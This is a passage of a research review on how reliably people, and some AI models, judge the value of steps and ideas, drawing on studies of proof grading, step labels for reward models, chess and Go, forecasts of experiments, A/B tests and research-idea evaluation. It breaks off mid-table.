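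The tools used in *Echoes of AI* date from late 2024, before coding agents became common. Borg and colleagues had people do the second stage without AI because they think humans must remain able to change code by hand. Where agents now do most of the maintenance, how much a shortcut hinders later work depends on how well an agent can handle it, and a human reviewer's sense of what is hard to read may be a poor guide to that.

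## Can people tell progress from plausible steps in proofs and games?

Mathematics and board games allow stricter tests than software, where nobody can say exactly what an approved change was worth. A computer can check some proofs line by line and can work out the true result of every move in many chess positions. In mathematics, people can easily confuse whether a step is correct with whether it makes progress. A step is correct if it follows from what came before, but it makes progress only if it raises the chance that the solver will finish.

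A student has to prove that if n is a positive whole number and n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. The student has written n² = 3x. Suppose 40% of students who get this far finish the proof. Here are three possible next lines, with invented probabilities.

| Next line | Correct? | Chance of finishing afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So n² is at least 3" | Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Divided by 3, n leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2" | Yes | 0.7 | +0.3 |
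| "So n = √(3x)" | Yes | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The line about remainders almost finishes the proof. If n leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, then n² leaves a remainder of 1, so n² can be divisible by 3 only if n is. Taking the square root leaves the student with an expression that gives no information about divisibility, though it is a natural step to try because the question is about n. The line "n² is at least 3" is true but doesn't help with the proof.

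All three lines read equally well, and someone who checks only for correctness would give them all full marks. To tell them apart, a reader has to imagine the rest of the proof. But an ideal mathematician would finish the proof after any of the three, so none of the lines would affect whether that person succeeds.

### Do mathematicians agree on what is correct?

Correctness should be easier to judge. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) had eight research mathematicians, none of them specialists in number theory, think aloud while reading short arguments in that field. Weber presented four of the arguments as students' attempts at the theorem about n² and 3, and four as submissions to an expository journal. Most of the mathematicians ran out of time before reading all eight arguments.

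The eight mathematicians' firm verdicts were nearly always right. All eight rejected the three arguments that contained serious errors. On four sound arguments they gave 15 verdicts of "valid" and one of "invalid", from someone who objected to an awkward opening. But four of the eight could not decide whether one step was valid in a proof that the *American Mathematical Monthly* had published, although one of the four thought the proof was probably valid.

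The remaining argument went straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. This follows because a prime number that divides a product must divide one of its factors. All eight mathematicians saw that this theorem would fill the gap, but they disagreed about whether a student could leave it out. Five called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on what the student's class had already proved.

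The mathematicians also accepted many steps without proving them. Weber counted 77 times when a mathematician was at first unsure of a step but then found a reason to accept it. The reason was a full proof of the step in 15 cases and an informal argument in 33. In another 19 cases the mathematician relied on examples, and in two of those on just one example. One mathematician tested a claim on the number 8, although the proof concerned only numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

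Checking some steps of a proof only against examples seems to be normal practice among mathematicians. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, describes a survey of 54 mathematicians who had refereed papers. When a statement in a proof was not obviously true, 43% said it was not uncommon for them to check it on one or more well-chosen examples and read on, while 28% disagreed. This is a reasonable use of limited time because a good example can expose a false claim quickly, but it will miss errors that show up only in unusual cases.

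Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) found deeper disagreement over a single argument in a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*. They gave 109 research mathematicians a purported proof that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c, and told them its author had submitted it to the *Mathematical Gazette*. The argument swapped the order of a limit and an integral without explaining why this was allowed. The swap works here, but it doesn't always. 29 mathematicians called the argument valid and 80 called it invalid, so two picked at random would agree only about 61% of the time. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted the argument, but only 17% of the pure mathematicians did.

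Different standards of validity explain this split better than carelessness does. After the participants had judged the argument, Inglis and colleagues told them that another mathematician had criticised the swap. More than 80% of both the pure and the applied mathematicians thought the criticism reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said the criticism was not enough to make it invalid.

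In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. Both disputed arguments had a gap that left them open to dispute, so they probably exaggerate how often mathematicians disagree. There is more reason for concern about long proofs. Weber and colleagues cite a 1972 estimate that half of published proofs contain errors, though many of these may be easy to repair.

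### How reliably do people grade AI-written proofs?

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 proofs by six language models as correct or incorrect. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About 43% of the proofs were correct. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If the double-graded proofs had the same mix of correct and incorrect as the rest, this is a kappa of about 0.80.

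Dekoninck and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate how often a judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, and independently of the other, then two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%. But the disagreements arose mostly because one judge had overlooked an error, and two judges may well miss the same subtle flaw. If both missed the same flaw in a further 5% of proofs, they would agree slightly more often, about 91% of the time, but each would be wrong on nearly 10% of the proofs. So 5% is closer to a lower limit than to a neutral estimate.

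Judges agree less when they have to rate how good an attempt is. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of AI models on research-level problems, several people graded the answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct olympiad solutions and had two experts grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

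| Study | What graders judged | Exact agreement | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Whether the proof is correct | 90.4% | – |
| *IMProofBench* | Whether the end result is correct | 93.7% | – |
| *IMProofBench* | Whether the logic is incorrect | 66.7% | – |
| *IMProofBench* | Whether the attempt shows mathematical insight | 68.9% | – |
| *IMProofBench* | Overall progress, from 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 89.6% |
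| Ospanov and colleagues | Grade, from 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% |

The progress grade comes closest to a judgment of value, though it describes how far an attempt got, not how likely someone is to complete it. *IMProofBench* treats 89.6% agreement within one point as reasonably reliable, but two people picking each of the four grades with equal probability would agree that closely 62.5% of the time. Agreement on faulty logic is weaker still, at 66.7%, which means a kappa of at most 0.33 if both graders report faulty logic equally often. The graders in this check knew less about the problems than the benchmark's usual graders, which may have lowered agreement.

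The olympiad experts had an easier task in one respect, because each planted error matched a deduction in a marking scheme, which lists the parts of a proof and the points for each. A marking scheme roughly measures progress, but only along a known route, so an unfamiliar approach that is close to success may earn few points.

Research mathematics has no marking scheme. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own work whose solutions they have not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a grading round that ran from March to June 2026, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the round covered 39 submissions from four AI systems, each with reports from at least two specialist referees. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of these proofs, after discarding one system's work because it contained so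 many errors. The referees had found 24 errors in 13 of the 16 proofs, and only 3 were correct. With so few correct, a finished-looking proof was poor evidence that the problem had been solved. First Proof picks hard problems, though, so the proportion of correct proofs would be higher for routine ones.

In the third batch, released in October 2026, 30 experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which should make it harder for good writing to pass as good mathematics. For correctness, a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero. This discourages bluffing, but it also gives no credit for honest progress.

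### Can a computer settle the question?

These studies measure graders against other graders. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, could provide a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion, but someone must first translate the written proof into Lean. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes two ways the translation can go wrong. The formal check may test a different inference from the one in the written proof, or the Lean statement may differ in meaning from the original claim. In either case, Lean can accept something the author never argued.

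*LeanPRM* (2026) shows that a failed check is also hard to interpret. It uses Lean to label steps in written proofs automatically, and it reports an audit of those labels by an AI model, Claude Opus 5. The model disagreed with only 1 of 52 "correct" labels on proofs, but it judged 13 of 30 steps labelled as mathematical errors to be sound. Most of those 13 were good steps whose Lean versions had failed for technical reasons. A human grader who disagreed with an error label would often be right, so a test of graders against Lean should rely mainly on proofs that pass.

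Even a perfect formal check would leave the student's three lines tied, because Lean would accept them all.

### How do researchers label steps?

Developers of AI models need many judgments of individual steps to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues (2023) used human annotators, whose data Zhang and colleagues describe as high-quality but expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the annotators with a model that continues repeatedly from each step, and labeled the step by how often the model succeeds. Setlur and colleagues (2024) proposed rewarding progress, measured as how much a step changes the chance of success.

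These labels can differ for the same step. A person checking the student's square root would mark it correct, but repeated continuation would give it about 0.1, and a measure of progress would give it −0.3. The last two differ because the chance of success depends on everything written so far. A line that adds nothing gets a high score if it follows a very good one, and a line that improves a poor start may still get a low score. The progress measure subtracts the chance of success before the step, which removes the credit for earlier lines.

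Computed labels are noisy. With 16 continuations from each position, the line about remainders would score higher than the idle line about 95% of the time, but only about 65% of the time if it raised the chance of finishing from just 0.4 to 0.5. Counting a step as good whenever at least one continuation succeeds is even less reliable, because the square root step would then count as good about 81% of the time.

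They can also be biased, because the usual measure of success is a correct final answer, which a model can reach after recovering from a false step or through a faulty argument. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on problems with checkable answers. When they required a correct proof as well as a correct answer, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%. A label based on o3's answers would therefore often credit faulty reasoning.

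Zhang and colleagues responded by combining repeated continuation with the judgment of a language model that reads the step, and *R-PRM* (2025) credits this combination with reducing noise. The two methods partly complement each other. A model that reads the step can catch a false step that happened to lead to the right answer, while the continuations can show that a correct step leads nowhere. But if the continuing model is weak, a step that only a stronger solver could use will look worthless.

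Later work has concentrated on correctness. *LeanPRM*'s labels record whether a step is valid. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes a similar emphasis in tests of process reward models. Several of these tests, including some built on the school-level problem sets GSM8K and MATH, require the model to find the first wrong step in a solution. Another, PRMBench, classifies errors under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Of these, simplicity is the closest to whether a step was worth taking. A model could find every first error and still be unable to tell which of several correct steps to choose. The same problem arises partway through long runs by AI agents.

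### What do chess and Go add?

When few pieces remain in a chess game, a computer can work backwards from every checkmate and record each position's exact value, which is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. A move is a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. No move can improve on the position's value, since that value already assumes the best play. A player can make progress only by making the remaining moves easier to find, just as the line about remainders helps a student but not an ideal mathematician.

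*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses chess to study how errors depend on the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position. Comparisons of error rates have to account for difficulty, because a beginner in easy positions can make fewer errors than a grandmaster in hard ones. Someone who moves at random will go wrong 5% of the time if 19 of 20 legal moves keep a win, but 95% of the time if only one does. The same is true of comparisons between proof graders, whose accuracy depends on how subtle the errors are.

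Go has too many positions for a computer to solve the full game, so researchers measure players against programs that are stronger than any human. AlphaGo's Move 37 is the most famous case of a misjudged move, but people remember it because it was surprising, and one move can't show how often experts overlook good ones.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

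This suggests that the professionals had been overlooking good moves for decades, even though they learned the result of every game. The result does not show which of the many moves deserved credit for the win. The programs could score each move separately, which gave players much more specific feedback.

Better judgment may not explain all of the improvement, however. Players can memorise a program's usual moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues compare periods before and after the programs arrived, so other changes in how professionals train could also have contributed. The program's estimates may also undervalue some human choices, because a move that wins for a program can be very hard for a person to follow up. A professional who avoids the move for that reason may have judged its value correctly for a human player.

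## How well do experts predict the results of experiments?

A Go program can score every move, but most steps people take have no such score. Experiments provide something close to one. A researcher tries a change on one randomly chosen group of people but not on another, and measures the difference. If other people have written down their forecasts beforehand, anyone can compare them with the result. The forecasts also don't affect what the participants do. However, experiments usually cover a short period, and each forecast concerns only one measured effect.

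### Forecasting a typing task

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 economists and psychologists to forecast the results of a simple online experiment. Nearly 10,000 people alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Each person worked under one of 18 treatments, such as payment by the point, delayed payment, donations to charity and comparisons with other participants. Each treatment had about 550 people, so the average scores were precise. The experts saw the results for three treatments and forecast the other 15.

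The experts did well as a group: their average forecast correlated 0.77 with the actual scores and missed them by about 5%. Individual experts missed by 8%, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them, largely because individual errors cancelled out. People who ask for advice usually hear from one expert, so the 8% figure is often more relevant. Averaging the forecasts of only five experts greatly improved accuracy.

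Experts with stronger credentials did not make more accurate forecasts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and frequently cited researchers were less accurate than others. Having written a paper on the topic of a treatment made no difference, and PhD students did at least as well as the experts. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to forecast better and PhD students to forecast worse.

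The experts' knowledge of psychology may also have added little. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared the experts' forecasts with a rule that drew straight lines between the three known results and assumed that only expected pay affects effort. The rule ignores delay, risk and the wording of an offer, yet it did about as well as the experts. A version that assumed people work as hard for charity as for themselves had a squared error about 30% lower, though this difference could be due to chance.

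The experts tended to overestimate psychological effects. Delaying payment by two weeks lowered the average score by 25 points, from 2,029 to 2,004, but the experts had expected a drop of 71. Bowen compared the rule with individual experts, so the comparison doesn't show that the rule would beat their average forecast.

### Being close and getting the order right

Experts' forecasts were somewhat closer to the results than undergraduates', clearly closer than MBA students', and much closer than online workers'. But DellaVigna and Pope found that experts were no better than the other groups at putting the treatments in the right order. In each group, the correlation between a person's ranking and the true ranking averaged about 0.4. If scores and forecasts follow bell curves, a person with that correlation would pick the better of two treatments about 64% of the time. Rankings based on a group's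 average forecasts were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.83 for experts and 0.95 for online workers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three treatments lead to scores of 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C | Average error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 1,800 | 1,900 | 2,000 | – | – |
| Ann's forecast | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 300 | Right |
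| Ben's forecast | 1,920 | 1,900 | 1,880 | 80 | Reversed |

Ben's forecasts are much closer to the actual results, but anyone who used them to choose a treatment would pick the worst of the three. Online workers were more like Ann. They often misjudged how many points people score in general, which shifts all the forecasts up or down together without changing their order.

Someone choosing among several next steps needs to rank them correctly, but deciding whether any of them is worth taking requires an accurate estimate of its value. Ann would choose the best treatment but might wrongly conclude that it isn't worth paying for.

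The typing task may make ordering look easier than it usually is, because some of the treatments differed in how much they paid, and most people can guess that higher pay leads to more effort. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes a case in which economists got the order wrong. Researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers and recorded how many they returned. The economists expected return rates of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for those with $13 and 66% for those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%, so people returned wallets more often when there was more money in them.

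Evans and colleagues found 104 papers containing forecasts by more than 41,000 people. They combined individual forecasts in six ways, such as taking the average or the most pessimistic one, and checked how often each method identified the better of two policies. Only some of the methods did better than guessing, so the accurate ranking in the typing task may not be typical.

### Experts expect effects to be too large

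The broadest evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite forecasts of their studies' results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference.

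Forecasters who were more confident in their accuracy tended to be less accurate. Vivalt (2025) attributes this to overconfident individuals, whom the platform can track across studies, and notes that most earlier research found otherwise. In the typing task, for example, PhD students, MBA students and online workers who expected to get more forecasts right were more accurate. Because the evidence is mixed, confidence is a poor reason to trust one forecaster over another.

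Bowen's analysis shows how large the overestimates can be. Three of the studies it covers are about nudges, which are small changes in how people receive information or choices, such as a reworded letter.

| What the researchers tested | Who made the forecasts | Average forecast | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 ways to get gym members to exercise | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | 1 extra visit every six weeks |
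| 22 text-message schemes promoting flu vaccination | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 more per 100 |
| Nudges in trials by two US "nudge units" | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 percentage points |

In all three studies, someone who forecast no effect would have done better than the scientists. For the nudge units' trials, the scientists' average squared error was 54.6, compared with 7.5 for a forecast of zero. The most experienced scientists, who had each run more than five such trials, still overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points.

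Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrate on the treatment and forget other influences on behaviour, such as people's work schedules, moods and the weather. Bowen also points out that researchers tend to study questions without obvious answers, so these results may have been unusually hard to predict.

But a forecast of zero for every nudge doesn't help anyone choose between nudges. Bowen's comparison shows that the scientists badly misjudged the size of the effects, but it doesn't show how well they could tell better nudges from worse ones. Forecasts that are too high but in roughly the right order are easy to improve. If past forecasts were about three times too large, as in the nudge units' trials, one can divide new ones by three without changing their order. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend this kind of correction and giving more weight to people who have forecast accurately before.

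AI models now predict the effects found in experiments more accurately than a forecast of no effect does. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always forecasting zero and 0.035 for forecasting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

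Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same effects, so the study can't show how far ahead of human experts the models are. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, a competition opening in December 2026 to forecast trial results, cites research in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments at least as well as people did.

### A failed pilot and a helpful hint

Experts might correct their optimism once they see evidence against it, and a trial in Pakistan gave them an opportunity to do so. Provincial politicians recorded phone messages for households in their constituencies, and some messages included a question that people could answer by pressing keys. The researchers measured whether this changed people's opinions of the politician and the government, and whether it made them more likely to hold the politician to account. Neither the pilot nor the full trial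 found an effect.

In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (2023), Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues asked 280 academics and policy researchers to forecast the results of the full trial. Their average forecasts were often more than five times the actual effects, and the forecasters remained too optimistic even after learning that the pilot had failed.

News of the pilot led some forecasters to expect fewer households to take part. Those who said they were unfamiliar with this kind of research lowered their estimate of the share that would answer the politician's question by 16 percentage points, while those who said they were familiar with it lowered theirs by only 0.4 points. The comparison is imperfect because the people who had seen the pilot's results also answered the questions in a different order, but it suggests that people who know a field well may be slower to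 give up on its ideas.

Discounting a failed pilot can be reasonable, since researchers who go ahead anyway may have fixed what went wrong. But the forecasters had other reasons to be cautious. Ahrenshop and colleagues note that about half of randomised trials in economics find no statistically significant effect, and argue that anyone without special insight into a trial should forecast no effect.

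People can also give too little weight to evidence that should raise their forecasts. For *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of about 6,200 people in Germany to predict the results of a separate experiment on public support for school spending. Among participants in that experiment who received no information about current spending, 77% wanted it to increase. The economists had predicted 65% on average, and the public 47%. The researchers told some members of the public that 78% had supported an increase in a similar survey in 2019. This raised their average forecast only to 53%, which was still less accurate than the forecast of the economists, who had not been told the 2019 result.

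The economists were also better than the public at predicting how information about current spending would change people's answers. Specialists in the economics of education did about as well as other economists, so the advantage seems to come from a general skill. The economists' explanations of their forecasts also suggest this. Nearly half described reasoning their way to an answer, whereas 57% of the public said they had relied on intuition. Members of the public who reasoned more systematically were more accurate, but still less accurate than the economists.

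Experts had a clearer advantage here than in the typing task, but it depended heavily on knowing the general level of support. Most of the public's error was the same kind as Ann's. With only three groups to compare, the experiment provides little evidence about whether experts are better at ranking many options.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of the results of a randomised trial on how access to language models affects laboratory work. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology.

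### Will a published result hold up?

Experts have a better record when they predict whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that it will appear again when somebody repeats the experiment. In four projects, hundreds of researchers made such predictions in surveys or prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) puts their accuracy at 58% to 86%, averaging 66% for surveys and 73% for markets.

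Forecasters probably predict replications better than new experiments mainly because they have more information. They can see the original study's sample size, the size of the effect and the strength of the statistical evidence. A surprising claim based on a small sample and a borderline result is an obvious candidate for failure. Nobody has comparable information about a new nudge. The question is also simpler, because forecasters only have to say whether an effect will reappear, not how large it will be.

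One of Bowen's comparisons supports the idea that the original results contain useful clues. A formula based only on the size of the original effect had a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every study a 50% chance. But the formula had an unfair advantage because Bowen fitted it to data from the replications.

Human forecasters did worse in the same comparison. Seventy-six psychologists estimated the chance that each of 44 published studies would replicate. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than if they had answered "50%" every time. Poor calibration was at least part of the problem, since they gave the studies an average 54% chance of replicating and only about 32% did.

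If 32% of studies replicate, someone who always predicts failure will be right 68% of the time, which is more accurate than the average survey. But Evans and colleagues found that forecasts correlated with replication outcomes at 0.47 for surveys and 0.54 for markets, so researchers seem able to tell which findings are more likely to replicate.

### Changes to web pages

Companies often test a new version of a web page by showing it to some visitors at random and the old version to the rest. These A/B tests give designers frequent, quick and fairly objective feedback. According to Kohavi and Thomke (2017), however, only 10% to 20% of the changes that experts design turn out to be improvements, even at companies with long experience of testing (cited in Dooskin, 2026, *The Judge Knows When It Knows*).

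Designers could have good judgment and still have this low success rate. Tests are cheap, so a change with a 15% chance of success may be well worth trying, and a successful website has probably already made the obvious improvements. But a designer who expects a typical new idea to succeed will usually be wrong.

In GoodUI's *Experiment Estimation Study*, more than 100 professionals made 1,391 guesses about how much each of 13 finished A/B tests had changed a measure such as sales. The median error was 2.7 percentage points, larger than most of the real effects. The professionals got the direction right about 64% of the time. But 10 of the 13 effects were positive, so someone who always guessed "positive" would have been right about 77% of the time.

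The professionals tended to expect improvements even from changes that did harm. Their median guess for those changes was 3.5 points too high. Years of experience made little difference. People who had seen a similar test had a median error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the others. Combining guesses reduced the random error but did not remove the optimistic bias, because the guessers shared it.

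Dooskin reports an even worse result. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running A/B tests, looked at both versions of a page from each of 50 tests and picked the one they thought had won. They were right 48.5% of the time. Their agreement with the results, corrected for chance, was −0.03 (kappa), though their agreement with one another was 0.53. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right, and the choices they felt most confident about were no more accurate than the rest.

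Squoosh, the company behind the paper, sells such predictions, so it benefits if human practitioners look bad at making them. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and also reports weak results for the company's own method. On 330 tests, an AI judge agreed with the recorded winners only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.14).

Low reliability can't explain why the practitioners predicted the results so poorly. By another of Dooskin's measures, a single practitioner's choices had a reliability of 0.54, high enough for them to correlate with the results at up to about 0.73. The practitioners seem to have shared beliefs about what makes a good page, but those beliefs barely predicted the results of these tests.

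The sample may have made the task harder than usual. Squoosh chose 25 tests that the new version won and 25 that the old version won, although the new version had won 76% of the tests in the marketing agency's library they came from. If the agency published the new version's losses mainly when they were surprising, the better-looking page would have lost in many of those 25 old-version wins. With only 50 tests, the confidence interval for kappa is −0.24 to 0.17, so the practitioners may have had a little skill.

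A larger survey, which Dooskin also cites, had a similar result. Kohavi offered a prize to anyone who could predict the results of at least six of eight real A/B tests. More than 200 practitioners tried, but they averaged 2.3 correct answers and nobody won. Dooskin describes this average as chance level, which would be right if each question had three possible answers, such as better, worse or no difference.

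## Can researchers tell which research ideas will work?

Testing a web page takes little effort, but a research idea can take months of work to evaluate. Researchers have to choose among ideas by reading descriptions, and they usually carry out only the ones they like. Measuring their accuracy properly requires carrying out ideas regardless of how promising they look.

### Carrying out ideas assigned at random

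Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out research ideas from an earlier study. Experts on language models had written some of the proposals, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve mathematical reasoning. Reviewers in the earlier study had read the proposals and scored them from 1 to 10.

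Si and colleagues let each researcher name preferred topics and then assigned each one an idea at random. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. They spent an average of 103 hours each, then handed in their code and a short paper. 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed the idea.

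| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Correlation | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

Reviewers had expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ideas by more than a point. On the scale for finished projects, a 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, and a 3 means no significant improvement. So the reviewers expected the typical AI idea to be a real advance, but the finished project scored between no improvement and mixed results. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures.

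The reviewers were right about how effective the human ideas would be on average, as the average effectiveness score hardly changed. But they had almost no idea which ones would do best, since the correlation between the scores before and after was only 0.02.

These correlations are very uncertain because the study had so few projects. For the effectiveness of AI ideas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the reviewers may have had some useful foresight that the study was too small to detect. The negative correlation for excitement could also easily be due to chance. The study is still evidence against strong foresight, at least for ideas of this kind.

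After execution, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Counting all 181 reviews separately made four of the five differences significant, but this treats several reviews of the same project as independent. These results therefore don't establish that the human ideas were better. It is safer to conclude that the reviewers had clearly preferred the AI ideas and that the results didn't support that preference.

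### What the reviewers had overlooked

Some reviewers judged how much an idea's success would be worth rather than how likely it was to succeed. One called an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" but thought it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once there were results, almost all reviewers took them into account. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out not to be markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

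Nobody could have known that result from the proposal, but other weaknesses were visible beforehand. Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Reviewers of the finished projects pointed out missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and doubts about whether a method would work more widely, all of which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. The amount of computing a plan needs doesn't depend on the outcome, so an attentive reader could have estimated it from the proposal.

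The AI proposals also included plans that were hard to carry out, but this explains little of the gap. One proposal named a dataset that did not exist. Another planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer objected to the lack of human evaluation. Six of the AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, compared with none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six ideas didn't shrink the gap.

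Differences in execution are probably not the explanation either. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers did spend fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 on average, compared with 113), which might have put those ideas at some disadvantage.

The outcome in this study is itself partly a matter of opinion. Effectiveness scores depend on measured results, but the overall score after execution correlated more closely with excitement (0.77) than with effectiveness (0.65). Reviewers who see results still reward ideas they find interesting. A 100-hour project is also short for research, and can only show whether an idea works on the first try.

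### Picking the better of two methods

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used an outcome that depends less on opinion. They took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks (standard tests of performance). The method that won on more benchmarks counted as better. The judges read a summary of each method, with the results removed, and predicted which would win.

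Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, such as reasoning and AI agents. About two-thirds of them had published on their assigned topic. They judged 45 pairs in total, taking about nine minutes over each, and the majority of the five was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could also look up older papers, was right on 29, or 64.4%. (Whether such models are a practical remedy is a question for later.)

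The model judged seven more pairs correctly than the experts did, but the sample is too small to say much about either. The confidence interval runs from about 35% to 63% for the experts' majority and from about 50% to 77% for the model, so the experts could have a modest amount of skill. Taking the most accurate expert on each topic raises the experts' score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked these experts using the same 45 pairs, so some of them may just have been lucky.

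The pairs may also have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them a "challenging" subset, although the only selection criterion they describe is topic. Their model was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs, which suggests that the 45 were harder than average, at least for the model. The methods also came from published papers, so somebody had thought each one good enough to publish or to use as a comparison, and the hopeless ideas that experts might easily have rejected were mostly missing.

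The experts seem to have disagreed a great deal about which ideas would work. On average, each expert agreed with the group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement on decisions at a leading AI conference. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the figure. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The web-page practitioners, by contrast, agreed fairly well and were still wrong.

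Wen and colleagues also looked at pairs in which the more mathematically complex method was the worse one. They report that complexity often misled the human experts but not the model. This fits a familiar worry that people mistake difficult mathematics for depth, but the evidence is weak. The human test had only 45 pairs in total, and anyone who uses complexity as a cue will do badly on pairs chosen because the cue fails. To know whether experts rely on complexity too much, we would also need to see how they did when the more complex method won. In a separate check on the full test set, the model was right on 79.7% of pairs where the more mathematical idea won and 73.8% of pairs where it did not, so it also seems to favor mathematical ideas slightly.

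### Agreement when nobody carries out the work

Much research has no benchmark that can show whether an idea works. AI safety research, for example, often concerns systems that do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses researchers' preferences as the standard.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This let the team check whether one pair's preferences matched those of the other pair, who had not been part of the conversation.

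| Judgments compared | Agreement | κ if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
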